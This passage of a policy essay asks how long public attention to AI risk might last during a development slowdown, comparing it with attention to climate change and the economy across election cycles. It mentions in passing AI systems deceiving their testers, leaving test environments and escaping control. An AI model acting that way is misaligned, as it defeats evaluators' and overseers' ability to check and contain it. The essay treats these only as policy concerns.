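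Other issues give some idea of the possible range. The shortest peak in attention to climate change lasted two calendar years, and the average was three. Worry about the economy lasted longer after the financial crisis, with more than half of Americans naming an economic problem in every Gallup survey from March 2008 to August 2013, about five and a half years. This is roughly what Downs would expect, because the economy affects almost everyone directly.

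Suppose, generously, that a surge of attention to AI risk began with the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and that a slowdown begins in December. The table shows how much of the slowdown and how many regular federal elections would fall within the surge.

| Length of surge | Six-week slowdown | Two-year slowdown | Ten-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years (climate, 2015–16) | All of it, no election | 19 of 24 months, no election | 19 of 120 months, no election |
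| Three years (climate average) | All of it, no election | All of it, one election | 31 of 120 months, one of five elections |
| Five and a half years (the economy after 2008) | All of it, no election | All of it, one election | 61 of 120 months, two of five elections |

Attention would easily last six weeks, but that is too short for the public to do much with it. The public could make better use of a surge in attention during a two-year slowdown, although the election comes near the end. If interest lasted only two years, it would fade about four months before the November 2028 election.

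A ten-year slowdown would need several surges of public attention. If AI followed the climate pattern, attention would be high in a little over a third of those years and during about two of the five elections. Opponents could wait to repeal the law until a year when attention was low, and they would have a stronger reason than most voters to keep following the subject. So the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants would depend heavily on institutions that can survive without much public interest.

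These lengths are rough because Hulme identified the climate peaks by year, without a fixed threshold, and because media attention isn't the same as public concern. AI also changes faster than the climate. That could make surges of attention to AI shorter, because other news soon replaces each story, or bring them closer together.

### Whether a slowdown would calm people or keep them interested

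A slowdown might reduce attention by appearing to solve the problem. People tend to lose interest in a problem when they think the government is dealing with it, and a law with "pause" in its title would give that impression. There would also be fewer powerful new models to report on. But a slowdown could also sustain attention by giving people something to fight about. A national halt would cost investors money and delay products that people want, and some companies would probably campaign against it. Existing systems could keep causing incidents. The news would also regularly cover China's progress, especially if China seemed to be catching up.

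A delay by one company, such as Anthropic's six weeks, will probably have little effect either way, because most people won't notice it. A national halt would be more likely to stay in the news, but much of the coverage might be about falling share prices and competition from Chinese models. The public could then learn very little about whether AI systems deceive their testers.

Scheduled votes could bring attention back to the risk. If Congress passed a one-year halt, it would have to debate the evidence again before renewing it, and both sides would have a reason to campaign. But a vote in a quiet year might end the halt just because its supporters had stopped paying attention.

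Regular reports probably wouldn't be enough by themselves to hold public attention. Three of Hulme's four peaks in attention to climate change came around major United Nations conferences, in 2009, 2015 and 2021. But the UN holds a climate conference every year, and most produced no peak. Attention seems to rise when people expect a decision. Outside evaluators could therefore publish a short report for specialists every few months, and a fuller one in the weeks before a vote or an election.

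New incidents would attract more attention than any report, but their timing is unpredictable, and a serious one might come too late to be useful. Compulsory reporting of small incidents and near misses would at least give journalists real events to cover. But if these reports became routine, readers might pay little attention even to one about an AI system leaving its test environment.

Campaigners could also follow the message test and talk about jobs and children. This would probably hold public attention on AI for longer, because more people would feel affected. Trippenbach and colleagues hope it would also create demand for laws that reduce the larger risks. But a parent worried about chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit, which would do nothing to stop a more capable system from escaping control.
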